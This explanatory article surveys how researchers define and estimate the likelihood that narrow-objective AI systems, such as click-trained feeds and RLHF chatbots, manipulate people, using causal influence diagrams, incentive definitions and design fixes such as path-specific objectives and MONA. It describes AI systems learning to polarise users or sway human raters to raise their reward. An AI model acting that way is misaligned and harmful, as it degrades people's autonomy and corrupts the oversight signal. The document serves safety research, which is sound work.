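# How Likely Are AI Agents with Narrow Objectives to Manipulate People? Methods and Estimates

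## What is being estimated, and what counts as manipulation?

AI manipulation is influence by an AI system that bypasses a person's reasoning instead of informing it. Sometimes a human orders it, as in a propaganda campaign. It can also arise when nobody wants it, because changing the people a system deals with can help it score better on its objective. Researchers in computer science, philosophy and law have tried to estimate how likely this unwanted manipulation is, and a large part of their disagreement is about what counts as manipulation.

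A simple example is a social media feed whose owner earns a small sum each time a user clicks on a post. The feed is a recommender system, a program that chooses which posts, videos or products each user sees. It is also an agent, a system that chooses actions because of the results it expects or because its training rewarded those results. Its objective is narrow because clicks are a single measurable target that leaves out most of what the user cares about, such as whether she is glad afterwards that she read the post.

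The feed can get more clicks by finding posts that suit the user's present tastes, or by changing those tastes, for example by showing her increasingly extreme political posts until she readily clicks on them. There is some reason to think that users with extreme tastes click more. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports that users with more extreme views engage more actively, so a ranking that rewards engagement pushes extreme posts up the list, where milder users click on them too. That finding is about what people consume and doesn't show whether their tastes change. In a simulation in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026), a feed that ignored the diversity of its content drove opinions to the extremes, but the simulated users engage only with what they agree with, while many real people also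 click on what enrages them.

A feed can learn to make users more extreme without anyone programming it to do so. Engineers can train a feed by reinforcement learning, in which the system tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and gradually takes actions more often if they earn a higher reward. If each click earns one point and training covers many months of clicks, the system's policy (its rule for choosing what to do) may come to favour extreme posts because they led to more points.

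Language models, the programs behind chatbots, raise a similar worry. They learn from huge collections of text to predict how a text continues. Developers often then tune them with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People judge the model's answers, developers fit a reward function to those judgements, and further training pushes the model towards answers that the function scores highly. Human approval is then the training signal, as clicks are for the feed, and people can approve of an answer because it is right or merely because it sounds confident.

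Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, describe growing fears about "the likelihood of humans falling victim" to AI agents that maximise narrow objectives, but give no figure for it. They conclude only that, without an agreed definition of manipulation and reliable ways to measure it, nobody can rule out that systems learn to manipulate people without their designers intending it.

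### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll and colleagues sort existing definitions of manipulation by four aspects, any of which a definition may include or leave out. They do not propose one of their own.

A system has an *incentive* for a behaviour if the behaviour raises the reward it receives in training. The feed has an incentive to change its users' tastes if changed tastes bring more clicks within the period that the training takes into account. The length of that period matters because no feed can get anyone addicted with one post. The system's power over people matters too, because it has no incentive to change someone if doing so is impossible or too hard to be worthwhile. Analysts can look for incentives by drawing a causal influence diagram, a graph with arrows that run from the system's decision through the variables it affects to its score. A system with an incentive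 may still never find the rewarding behaviour, because it had too little data or training or because it settled on another decent strategy. The objective is also not the only source of manipulation, since a language model can pick up manipulative habits by imitating the novels and web pages in its training data.

In this scheme, a system *intends* a behaviour if one can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. Carroll and colleagues use this definition to pick out systems that reliably act on their incentives, and they stress that they are making no claim about minds or moral status.

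*Covertness* is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her behaviour, beliefs or preferences. Carroll and colleagues think it is probably a precondition of manipulation, because influence that a person knows about is persuasion if she assents to it and coercion if she does not. But it is hard to say what has to stay hidden. For example, most users know that a feed exists but not how it picks posts. Asking users what they are aware of is a poor test of covertness, since people misunderstand the systems they use and tend to say yes when a question suggests that something influenced them.

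Some recent work defines manipulation by the secrecy of the goal. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) describes covert optimisation for an undisclosed objective that the user has not consented to, and *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user. A feed might not count as manipulative by that standard, since many people have heard that its owner makes money from their attention. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses a looser definition, influence without the person's full awareness or understanding, and adds that researchers disagree about how to tell harmful manipulation from legitimate influence.

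The philosopher Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, argues that manipulation does not have to be hidden. A subscription that takes a minute to start but an afternoon to cancel manipulates customers even when they can see what is happening. He also argues that requiring manipulation to be hidden would shift responsibility for preventing it from the manipulator to the victim, because the victim could end it by noticing it.

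The last element is *harm*. On one account that Carroll and colleagues discuss, an action harms a person if she would have been better off, on balance, without it. Applying this to the feed requires knowing what the user would have been like without it. Her tastes when she signed up are a bad comparison, because people change anyway and some changes are good, as when a news feed keeps a reader informed. Researchers have therefore tried to estimate the "natural shifts" that people would undergo with no recommender. But "no recommender" could mean random posts, chronological posts, a competitor's feed, or no platform at all, and the user's natural shift might itself have been towards the extremes. Some researchers avoid these judgements by counting every intentional influence as manipulation, but that definition includes software that orders maths exercises so that pupils learn faster.

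### Manipulation as a part of persuasion

Researchers at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, start from a different place. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, take persuasion as the broad category: influence that shapes a belief or an action and that the person could, at least in theory, resist. It takes in rational persuasion, which offers relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence, and manipulation. On their definition an output is manipulative if it meets three conditions together:

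- It reaches users in a manner likely to shape, reinforce or change their behaviours, beliefs or preferences.
- It works by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information.
- It is likely to degrade the autonomy, quality or integrity of their decision-making.

Many real messages mix the two kinds. For example, a fitness coach may cite good evidence for exercise and shame the client about his body in the same message.

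This definition does not require intent. El-Sayed and colleagues quote a well-known formulation from Daniel Susser, one of their co-authors, that refers to "intentionally and covertly" influencing someone, but their own definition depends on what an output is likely to do. A reader can therefore apply it to a transcript without knowing how the system came to produce it. Covertness also matters less, because their definition includes influence through emotions the person is fully aware of, such as fear, when those emotions conflict with her considered judgement.

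They also distinguish harm of process, which is damage to a person's capacity to decide for herself, from harm of outcome, which is any bad result that follows. Honest argument can also lead to harm of outcome. For example, someone convinced by good reasons to eat more healthily may go on to develop an eating disorder. Carroll and colleagues think a definition of manipulation need not include harm. Building on the DeepMind account, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* that manipulation always does harm of process, while harm of outcome depends on whether the attempt succeeds and whether the change goes against the person's interest. Researchers can look for harm of process in what a system writes, but to measure harm of outcome they need to find out what happened to the reader and what would have happened to her otherwise.

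Deception, coercion and nudging are easy to confuse with manipulation. Deception means deliberately causing a false belief. Both groups treat it as a special case of manipulation, which can also work with truths. For example, a list of recent plane crashes may keep someone off a flight. Coercion openly reduces a person's acceptable options to one, so that giving in is reasonable. Nudging changes how a choice is presented, for example by switching the default on an organ donor form, without removing options or changing what they cost.

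### One feed, three counts

In an example with invented numbers, the feed shows each user 100 posts a month. A user with mild tastes clicks on 20 of 100 moderate posts and 15 of 100 extreme ones. A month of extreme posts shifts her tastes, and from then on she clicks on 30 of 100 extreme posts. A year of moderate posts brings 12 × 20 = 240 clicks, while a year of extreme posts brings 15 + 11 × 30 = 345. A feed whose training rewards a year's clicks will, if it learns well, show extreme posts even though they bring fewer clicks in the first month.

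*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) summarises a test of intention by Ward and colleagues that looks only at behaviour. An agent causes an outcome intentionally if that outcome is its reason for choosing one policy over another. The test supposes that the outcome will happen regardless and checks whether an alternative policy would then serve the agent equally well. Suppose the user's tastes will shift after the first month whatever the feed shows her. The feed would then get 20 + 330 = 350 clicks by showing moderate posts in that month, but only 345 by showing extreme ones. The extreme posts were worthwhile only because they caused the shift, so by this test, the feed intended it.

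Early in its training, the same feed still shows each user a random mix of posts to learn what gets clicks. By chance, some users receive mostly extreme posts for a month, and their tastes shift too. The reward, and therefore the incentive, is the same as before. These users also know as little as those in the earlier case and end up in the same state. But because the posts were picked at random, the system did not choose them in order to shift anyone's tastes.

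Finally, imagine a feed that is rewarded only for the next click, and whose users prefer provocative posts from the start. They click on 22 of every 100 extreme posts and 20 of every 100 moderate ones, so the feed shows extreme posts because they get more clicks. Users' tastes shift as before, but the shift adds nothing to the feed's reward, and the feed would choose the same posts if the shift were going to happen anyway.

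Assume that the influence is covert and harmful in all three cases. The verdicts then come out as follows.

| What the definition requires | Feed with a year-long reward | Same feed, still choosing at random | Feed with a next-click reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covertness, harm, incentive and intent | Manipulation | Not manipulation | Not manipulation |
| Covertness, harm and incentive | Manipulation | Manipulation | Not manipulation |
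| Covertness and harm | Manipulation | Manipulation | Manipulation |

If each feed had shifted the tastes of a million people, the number of manipulated people would be one, two or three million depending on the definition of manipulation, even if everyone agreed on the facts about the feeds and their users.

### Whether a machine needs intent

The feed that chooses at random is the best argument for requiring intent. Carroll and colleagues consider a similar case, in which a system does something covert, harmful and rewarding while exploring. They find that a definition that counts this as manipulation is too lax, because the system does not behave that way consistently. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman similarly argue in *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) that intent separates manipulation by chance from a systematic pattern that serves some outcome. Intent also helps predict what a system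 will do. Unlike a system that changes people as a side effect, one that changes them because doing so increases its reward has an incentive to switch to another method when its owner blocks the first, and probably will.

However, nobody agrees on how to measure intent in a machine. Carroll and colleagues review one proposal by their co-author Hal Ashton, a legal and AI scholar. Its criteria are whether the system had alternatives, could observe the result, foresaw that its action would cause the result, and benefited from it. Establishing what a system foresees requires access to its internal model of the world, which one can't simply read off from a language model. The invented feed passed Ward's test so neatly only because its numbers were visible.

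Klenk objects on other grounds. He describes website software that tries out several designs on visitors and automatically installs whichever sells most. The winning design may contain tricks that the site's owner never thought of or looked at. A definition that requires an intention to trick people misses this case, as well as manipulation that emerges from an AI system's own automated behaviour, which Klenk thinks may be a much greater threat than deliberate misuse. He proposes *indifference* as the criterion. Influence is manipulative if it aims at an effect and the means are not chosen to reveal reasons to the person. He applies this directly to recommender systems, and counts one as manipulative if it shows content because it holds attention. The criterion handles the next-click feed well, but it is very broad. A feed that showed only moderate posts and did not change its users at all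 would still count if it chose those posts for their clicks. Nearly everyone with an account would then count as manipulated.

Lawyers face the same problem. According to *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025), an AI system lacks a "guilty mind" and would generally fail a criminal law test of intention, though an intention can be imputed to it from its designer, its product, its user or its foreseeable effects. The EU's AI Act bans certain "purposefully manipulative" techniques, but under the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, an intention to distort behaviour is sufficient but not necessary. The ban also covers systems that manipulate people "without any human intending them to do so", for example because they learned manipulative techniques from their training data. It does not cover "merely incidental" behaviour, as long as the provider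 has taken suitable precautions where significant harm is reasonably likely. The guidelines are non-binding, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), and the Court of Justice has final authority over how the Act is interpreted.

For counting affected people, dropping intent seems the better choice, because the user of the next-click feed is no better off if the system had no plan. The argument from accidents supports requiring that a behaviour be regular, which can be tested by whether it recurs more often than in some comparison condition, without any finding about plans. Current practice already tends to measure frequency rather than intent. Akbulut and colleagues write that manipulation "deliberately" circumvents reasoning, but they record how often manipulative cues appear in a model's messages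 under different instructions. Intent is still worth knowing when forecasting how a system will behave after its owner has changed the rules, and it should be reported separately from the count.

### What "how likely" leaves open

Even after manipulation is defined, its probability depends on the unit, period and severity being considered. Suppose a chatbot writes a manipulative message 0.1% of the time, again an invented figure, and a user receives 20 messages a day. If each message is an independent draw, the probability that the user receives at least one manipulative message is about 45% in a month and 99.9% in a year. If the chatbot is popular, it is practically certain to manipulate someone. If one manipulative message in 10,000 leads to serious harm, the user's yearly risk of serious harm is about 0.07%, or about 7,300 people a year among ten million such users.

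Independence is a strong assumption because people differ in how open they are to persuasion. El-Sayed and colleagues list age, mental health, personality and knowledge of the subject among the factors that matter. If vulnerable users are manipulated more often than others, the same number of incidents affects fewer people, and affects them more severely.

A study can also miss manipulation if the unit it examines is too small. No single post in the year-long feed need be manipulative, since each is an ordinary political post and the influence comes from the sequence. El-Sayed and colleagues expect something similar from chatbots, which can persuade people over long conversations in steps too small to notice. The same sentence can also be manipulative in one context and innocent in another. Klenk's example is "you promised to give it to me!", which may be part of a guilt trip or just a reminder.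 Anyone who counts manipulative sentences without knowing their history will therefore miss some and wrongly include others.

Law and science use different thresholds for severity. The AI Act's ban applies only where a technique causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm, and the European Commission excludes minor effects on a person's decisions. Akbulut and colleagues deliberately measure milder effects, because inflicting serious harm on participants would be unethical and because small harms to individuals may add up to a large one for society. A rate from such an experiment therefore does not estimate how often systems break the law.

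The evidence covers four quantities. *Incentive* is whether, and by how much, influencing people would change a system's score. *Propensity* is how often the system attempts manipulation in a stated setting. *Efficacy* is how much, or how often, an attempt changes what a person believes or does. *Exposure* is how many people encounter the system, and how often. For the feed, incentive would be the 105 extra clicks a year, propensity the share of users to whom it shows the extreme diet, efficacy the share of those users whose tastes then shift, and exposure the size of its audience.

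None of these quantities can substitute for another. In experiments with 10,101 participants, Akbulut and colleagues found that the frequency of a model's manipulative cues did not consistently predict whether it changed people's minds or behaviour. They call their measure of success "persuasive efficacy" because a good argument, rather than manipulation, may have changed a participant's mind. An estimate of risk would have to combine all four quantities for the same system and the same kind of user, but few studies measure more than one or two.

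What a study can estimate depends on its set-up. Carroll and colleagues distinguish studies by whether the AI system is deployed or a toy, and by whether the users are real people or simulated by programs. Simulations cost little to run and harm nobody, but their results depend on assumptions about how preferences change, which researchers do not understand well. Laboratory studies with real people seldom last long enough to detect slow changes in preferences. Audits of deployed systems with real users would be the most realistic, but the companies that own the systems have no obvious incentive to let outsiders examine them, and proof of manipulation would hurt those companies.

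## Can a diagram of the system show whether it gains from influencing people?

Researchers can study a system's incentives before it exists, because they only need to know what the system can affect and what raises its score. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives a method for doing this with causal influence diagrams. For some designs, the method proves that the system has nothing to gain by changing its users. For others, it proves only that a gain is possible, and whether the system would pursue it depends on numbers that aren't in the diagram.

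### From a diagram to an expected score

A causal influence diagram consists of nodes and arrows, and the arrows never form a loop. The *decision node* is the system's choice, such as which post to show. *Utility nodes* make up the system's score, such as the number of clicks. Anything else that matters, such as the user's opinion, is a *structure node*. An arrow into the decision node means that the system can observe the node it comes from before choosing, and any other arrow means that one node directly affects another.

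A minimal diagram of a feed has three nodes: the post, the user's opinion and the clicks. An arrow runs from the post to the clicks because some posts are more appealing than others. Another runs from the post to the opinion, and a third from the opinion to the clicks. Everitt and colleagues also use a fuller version that adds the user's original opinion and a model of that opinion, which the feed uses to choose the post.

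The arrows show which nodes depend on which, but not how much. To calculate anything, the analyst must give every node except the decision a *structural function*, a rule that computes the node's value from the nodes that point to it and a random term. For example, the function for the user's opinion might be "extreme if the post was polarising and a random number between 0 and 1 fell below 0.1, otherwise mild". The random terms stand for whatever the diagram omits, and the method assumes they are independent of one another.

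The decision node has no function assigned to it until the system adopts a policy. Once it does, the model gives a probability for every outcome and therefore an expected score. A policy is *optimal* if no other policy has a higher expected score. The analysis assumes that the system finds an optimal policy and requires no knowledge of how the system works inside. Researchers still use this formalism. For example, *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) applies it to the problem of getting an AI system to reveal what it knows.

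### Clicks if only the opinion had changed

A polarising post can affect clicks in two ways. It may be more or less appealing than a neutral post, and it may change the user's opinion, which affects what she clicks on later. Everitt and colleagues separate these effects with a *nested counterfactual*, in which the answer to one "what if" question becomes the input to another.

Suppose the feed shows a neutral post. The analyst works out what the user's opinion would have been after a polarising post, puts that opinion into the model, keeps the neutral post, and calculates the clicks. If $D$ is the decision, $O$ the opinion and $U$ the clicks, then $O_d$ is the opinion that decision $d$ would have produced, and $U_{O_d}$ is the number of clicks there would be with that opinion and the post the feed actually showed.

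In *Incentives from a causal perspective*, Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain the same idea by imagining that the system has two copies of its decision. One copy affects the world only through the user's opinion, and the other affects it in every other way. The system has an incentive to control the user's opinion if changing the first copy would change the system's score.

Formally, a system has an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable $X$, given its observations $\mathbf{pa}^D$, if for every optimal policy $\pi^*$

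$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid \mathbf{pa}^D] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U \mid \mathbf{pa}^D].$$

The right-hand side is the expected score under the policy. The left-hand side is the expected score if $X$ alone had the value that decision $d$ would have given it. The 2021 definition does not specify which $d$ to use. An earlier version, in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020), requires only that some alternative decision makes a difference in some situation that can occur.

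The incentive is "instrumental" because controlling the variable is a means to a higher score. Side effects don't count, so the next-click feed in section 1 has no instrumental control incentive on its users' tastes, however much it shifts them. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) therefore defines a broader concept, the *impact incentive*, which covers influence on a variable whether it helps the system's score or is a side effect. That concept suits the definitions of manipulation that require only covertness and harm.

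### The path test

An analyst can check for a possible instrumental control incentive without any numbers. A diagram admits one on a variable if and only if the arrows lead from the decision to that variable and then on to a utility node. The minimal feed admits one on opinion because it contains the path post → opinion → clicks.

The test is *sound*, meaning that if there is no such path, the incentive is absent in every model that fits the diagram. If no path leads from the decision to the opinion, a different decision would have left the opinion unchanged. If no path leads from the opinion to the clicks, changing the opinion would not affect the clicks. In both cases the two sides of the definition are equal, so there is no incentive.

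The test is also *complete*, meaning that if there is a path, at least one choice of structural functions produces the incentive. No test that uses only the arrows could therefore be better. But the incentive may not exist in the system at hand, because the functions that describe real users may differ from the ones in the proof.

Finding no path is therefore much more informative than finding one, and paths are very common. If a maths app is scored on its pupils' exam results, there is a path from the exercise through the pupil's skill to the results. If a chatbot learns from human ratings, there is a path from its answer through the rater's beliefs to the rating. The maths app has a path even if all it does is teach, so the test doesn't distinguish manipulation from teaching.

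An older concept, *value of control*, is easy to confuse with this incentive. A variable has positive value of control if the system could get a higher expected score by setting that variable directly, whether or not it has any way to do so. A variable passes the graphical test if a path leads from it to the score after the analyst deletes the arrows for observations that cannot help the system choose. In the fuller diagram of the feed, the user's original opinion passes, even though the feed cannot change what she thought before she signed up.

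Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, used value of control to test which variables an agent has an incentive to control. Carey and colleagues object that, by this test, a chess program would always have an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, even if it had no way to do so. The instrumental control incentive avoids this problem by requiring that the agent's decision can affect the variable.

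### When polarising pays

In an example with invented numbers, a feed chooses one post and then shows the user ten more posts that it doesn't get to choose. Users click on a neutral post with probability 0.30 and on a polarising one with probability 0.25. The neutral post leaves the user's opinion alone. The polarising post makes her extreme with probability *q*, and an extreme user clicks on each of the ten later posts with probability 0.60 instead of 0.30. The expected clicks are:

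- Neutral post: 0.30 + 10 × 0.30 = 3.30
- Polarising post: 0.25 + 10 × (0.30 + 0.30*q*) = 3.25 + 3*q*

The polarising post is better for the feed if 3*q* is more than 0.05, so *q* must exceed 1/60, or about 1.7%.

If *q* is 1%, the polarising post brings 3.28 expected clicks and the neutral post brings 3.30, so every optimal policy shows the neutral post and leaves the user's opinion unchanged. The feed has an instrumental control incentive if expected clicks would change when the user saw the neutral post but held the opinion she would have had after the polarising one. Expected clicks would then be 0.30 + 10 × 0.303 = 3.33 instead of 3.30, so the feed has the incentive.

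The same is true for every *q* above zero. Below the threshold, giving the user the opinion she would have had after the polarising post raises the clicks from 3.30 to 3.30 + 3*q*. Above it, the optimal policy shows the polarising post, and giving her the opinion she would have had after a neutral post reduces the clicks from 3.25 + 3*q* to 3.25. A perfectly trained feed can therefore have an instrumental control incentive on opinion and still change no one's opinion. At 1%, showing the polarising post would gain the feed 0.03 clicks from the change in opinion but lose 0.05 on the post itself.

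The definition also requires only a difference in score, not a gain. Suppose extreme users click less, with probability 0.10 on each later post. The neutral post is then best for every *q*, and the feed could not improve its score even if it could set opinions directly. But the nested counterfactual is 3.30 − 2*q*, so the feed still has the incentive under the definition. Carey describes the incentive as a tendency to gain utility by influencing something, which on a natural reading excludes this case.

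Definitions of intention come closer to predicting what the feed does. Everitt, Fox and colleagues describe one by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, under which an agent intends to influence a variable if it would act differently when its decision had no effect on that variable. This is similar to the test by Ward and colleagues that section 1 applied to a feed. If the choice of post could not affect the user's opinion, the neutral post would always be ahead by 0.05 clicks. A feed with *q* at 10% would then switch to the neutral post, so by this definition it intends to change the user's opinion. A feed with *q* at 1% does not intend this, because it already shows the neutral post.

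In the original example, where extreme users click more, the concepts compare as follows.

| Chance that the polarising post makes the user extreme | Clicks after polarising post | Best post | Value of control over opinion | Instrumental control incentive | Intention to change opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.25 | Neutral | 3.00 clicks | No | No |
| 1% | 3.28 | Neutral | 3.00 clicks | Yes | No |
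| 10% | 3.55 | Polarising | 2.75 clicks | Yes | Yes |

If the feed could make a user extreme at will, it would get 6.30 clicks by showing that user a neutral post. The value of control is the difference between that figure and the best policy's score. All three rows fit the same diagram, and the test for intention has the same graphical condition as the instrumental control incentive, according to Everitt, Fox and colleagues. An analyst therefore can't tell from the arrows alone which row a real feed belongs to.

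### From a possible incentive to a probability

To estimate how likely the feed is to polarise people, an analyst needs to know how large the effects are. The polarising post pays if

number of later posts × *q* × rise in click probability > immediate loss.

The threshold for *q* is 1/60 with ten later posts and 1/600 with a hundred, so a company could turn polarisation into a net gain for its feed just by counting clicks over a longer period.

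An analyst's uncertainty about *q* implies a probability that the system gains from the polarising post, but the diagram doesn't show how likely each value of *q* is. An analyst who thinks *q* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 5% should put that probability at two thirds. One with the same diagram who is confident that *q* is below 1% should put it near zero.

Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not help compare, for example, the strength of different incentives. However, their definition suggests a way to measure strength. They note that the incentive corresponds to what causal statisticians call a *natural indirect effect*, the part of a decision's effect that runs through a given variable. In the example, switching from the neutral to the polarising post has an indirect effect of 3*q* clicks through opinion and a direct effect of −0.05. An analyst who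 knew the structural functions could calculate both effects and add them up, but nobody knows those functions for real users.

The feed also has to find the best policy. With *q* at 2%, the polarising post brings 3.31 clicks instead of 3.30, and the feed would have to show each post to about 190,000 users for that difference to reach two standard errors. With *q* at 10%, about 350 users per post would be enough. These sample sizes assume that clicks are independent given the user's opinion. A feed with less data could easily settle on the wrong post. A large platform has enough users to detect even the small difference, if its training method credits the later clicks to the earlier post.

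Finally, the diagram has to be correct. Everitt and colleagues think this is manageable because many of the causal relationships follow from the designers' choices. But a diagram that looks reasonable can still be wrong. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) discusses an objection by the AI researcher Paul Christiano about *actor-critic* systems, a common design in reinforcement learning. In these systems, a critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and an actor picks the action that the critic rates highest.

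If the analyst treats the critic as the only agent, with accurate prediction as its goal, the path test finds no incentive to influence the world or the reward, even though the system as a whole acts to get more reward. An accurate diagram would have two agents, but the path test applies only to diagrams with one. If the analyst merges the two components into a single agent, the test finds the expected incentive. A company that built its feed this way could therefore draw a diagram that shows no incentive to influence users while the feed was learning to influence them.

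### Rewarding predicted clicks

The path test also suggests that designers can remove an incentive by redesigning the system so that the path no longer exists. Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding the feed for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences, instead of for her actual clicks. The post can still change her opinion, but her new opinion no longer affects the score, so the path through it is gone. The feed still has an incentive to find posts that the model predicts she will like.

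In the worked example, a fixed model of the mild user predicts 0.30 clicks for the neutral post, 0.25 for the polarising one, and 0.30 for each later post, whatever came before. The neutral post therefore has the higher predicted total, 3.30 clicks to 3.25, for every value of *q*.

This works only if the model predicts what the original user would click. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if the feed offered that post on its own. In practice, a company is more likely to train its model on records of past users, which contain the effects of earlier influence. Suppose *q* is 10%. In the records, a neutral post and the ten posts after it brought 3.30 clicks on average, while a polarising post and the ten after it brought 3.55. A model that learns to predict this total will score the polarising post higher, and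 the feed will polarise its users even though its reward never depends on what they do next.

Kenton and colleagues identified this flaw. The safe and unsafe versions have the same causal influence diagram, because in both, no arrow runs from the current user's changed opinion to the predicted clicks. They differ in how the company obtained the model.

To make the difference visible, Kenton and colleagues add a second node for each variable, representing the rule that governs it. For example, one new node represents how posts change opinions. Changing that rule would change the records of past users, and therefore the model's predictions and the policy that the feed learns from them. They interpret this as a sign that the feed is influencing people in a goal-directed way, since it adapts to how people respond to influence. They conclude that the path test is reliable only if the rule for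 each non-decision variable is independent of the other rules. That condition is often reasonable, but a user model trained on past behaviour violates it.

Their test for goal-directed influence uses their definition of an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider. A mouse that has learned to go right for cheese is an agent, because it would learn to go left if someone moved the cheese. On this definition, a trained feed with a frozen policy is usually not an agent, because it no longer adapts, but the feed together with its training process is one. Testing a feed therefore requires retraining it under changed conditions, which is much easier with simulated users than with real ones.

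Even a correct user model doesn't stop the feed from changing users' opinions. A commenter on *Counterfactual control incentives*, a critique on the Alignment Forum, points out that the redesigned diagram still has an arrow from the posts to the user's opinion. The redesign removes the feed's incentive to change that opinion, but not its ability. If the polarising post were more appealing, the feed would still show it and make some users extreme as a side effect, as the next-click feed in section 1 does.

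### Leaving opinion out of the score

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) generalises the idea of a fixed user model. It calls part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to specify a reward for it and deliberate action on it can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs may be an example. To penalise a company's feed for bad changes to people's beliefs, someone would have to specify which beliefs are desirable. The paper instead proposes an objective that excludes the effect the feed has through people's beliefs.

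To do this, the trainer chooses a default action and estimates how beliefs would develop after it. The trainer then scores each possible action as if beliefs had developed that way. If the default in the worked example is the neutral post, the neutral post scores 3.30 and the polarising post 3.25, whatever the value of *q*. If the default is to pick one of the two posts at random, both scores rise by 1.5*q* and the neutral post still scores higher. A frozen user model is the special case in which beliefs are assumed to stay as they were at the start.

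Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the result with an agent that has to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long route earns a reward of 1, and a short route earns 10, but a person is standing in the way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short route. An agent with a path-specific objective takes the long route, but if the person ends up in the river by accident, it takes the short one. A feed trained this way would have no incentive to make a user extreme, but if she became extreme for another reason, it would show her whatever extreme users click on.

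They also tested the method in a simulated recommender with ten types of users and ten types of articles. They assumed that users become more interested in whatever topics the system shows them. Three versions of the path-specific objective slowed the drift in users' preferences compared with ordinary training, with no meaningful loss of accuracy, and added less than 15% to the training time. None of them stopped the drift, and even a system that chose articles at random caused some.

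Removing an incentive is therefore safe only if the delicate part of the world is also *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at it seldom damage it. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think critically while others try to influence them from many directions. Their simulation assumes nearly the opposite about people's interests. If real users are like the simulated ones, a feed with no incentive to change their interests will still do so, only more slowly. The diagram can't show whether people's interests are stable, because that depends on how people react to ordinary recommendations.

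Another problem is that experiments alone cannot identify the effect the objective is supposed to reward when a system acts over several time steps. What happens at one step later affects the score both through the user's beliefs and in other ways, and no experiment can fully separate the two. Trainers need a simulation or further assumptions to estimate the effect. According to Farquhar and colleagues, even a poor estimate removes the incentive, provided that the assumed beliefs do not depend on what the agent does.

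### Many decisions, and degrees instead of yes or no

The 2021 method covers only one decision, but real feeds make thousands about each user. Everitt, Fox and colleagues describe two ways to extend the method. The analyst can study one decision while holding the policies for all the others fixed, but this is unrealistic if those policies would adapt. The analyst can instead treat the whole policy as a single decision, but then the diagram no longer shows which choice the incentive applies to.

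*MONA* (2025) applies the path test to each step of a training method of the same name, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent has a control incentive at each step on every state and reward from that step onwards. Under MONA, the incentive covers only the current step's state and rewards, which include an overseer's approval. A feed trained with MONA would have no incentive to shift someone's tastes now to get more clicks next month. But the proof doesn't rule out manipulation within a step. If one step is a chatbot's whole reply, there may still be a path from the reply through the overseer's beliefs to the overseer's approval.

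*The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) adapts Koller and Milch's concept of *strategic reliance* to describe how decisions depend on each other. One decision relies on a second if changing the rule for the second can change which rule is best for the first. In the worked example, the later posts were fixed. If the feed also chose those posts, it might benefit from polarising users only if it then served content that extreme users like. In that case, a company could remove the benefit by restricting the later posts, without restricting the earlier choice. Checking for strategic reliance, like the path test, gives a yes-or-no answer.

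Other researchers have developed measures that come in degrees. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), MacDermott, Fox and colleagues define *maximum entropy goal-directedness*. They start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that a system has a goal to the extent that assuming the goal helps predict what the system does. They model how a system would behave if it were pursuing a given objective, then use the model to measure how goal-directed its actual behaviour is. They also provide a version for when the objective is unknown.

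An earlier measure by Orseau and colleagues gives the probability that a system is better described as an "agent" than as a "device". *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) reports that Orseau's team tested the measure only in small grid worlds, and attempts experiments in more complex environments.

Both numbers measure how well a description in terms of goals fits a system's behaviour, not the probability that it will manipulate people. A feed can pursue clicks very consistently without changing anyone. It is also hard to tell from behaviour alone whether a system aims to change people. If a feed always shows the polarising post, its behaviour fits both the goal of getting clicks and the goal of making people extreme. To tell the two apart, an experimenter could retrain the feed on users who click less when they become extreme, and see whether it stops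 showing that post.

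## Do recommendation algorithms learn to change their users?

Whether a recommender can raise its score by changing its users depends on how people react to what it shows them, which a causal diagram doesn't specify. To fill this gap, some researchers train recommenders on simulated users whose tastes change according to a rule. In several of these simulations, the recommender learned to change its users because doing so raised its score. Other researchers randomly assign real people to different feeds and then ask about their opinions. These experiments show that a feed can shift some political attitudes within weeks, but they don't show that an algorithm learned to shift them because doing so raised its score.

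### Incentives that the training method hides

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) considers a recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. The recommender can raise its score by predicting better, or by changing its users so that they are easier to predict. An *auto-induced distributional shift* is a change that a learning system causes in the data it receives. It can happen because existing users' interests change, or because some kinds of user leave while others stay. Such a shift isn't always bad. For example, a good collision alarm changes its own data by preventing crashes.

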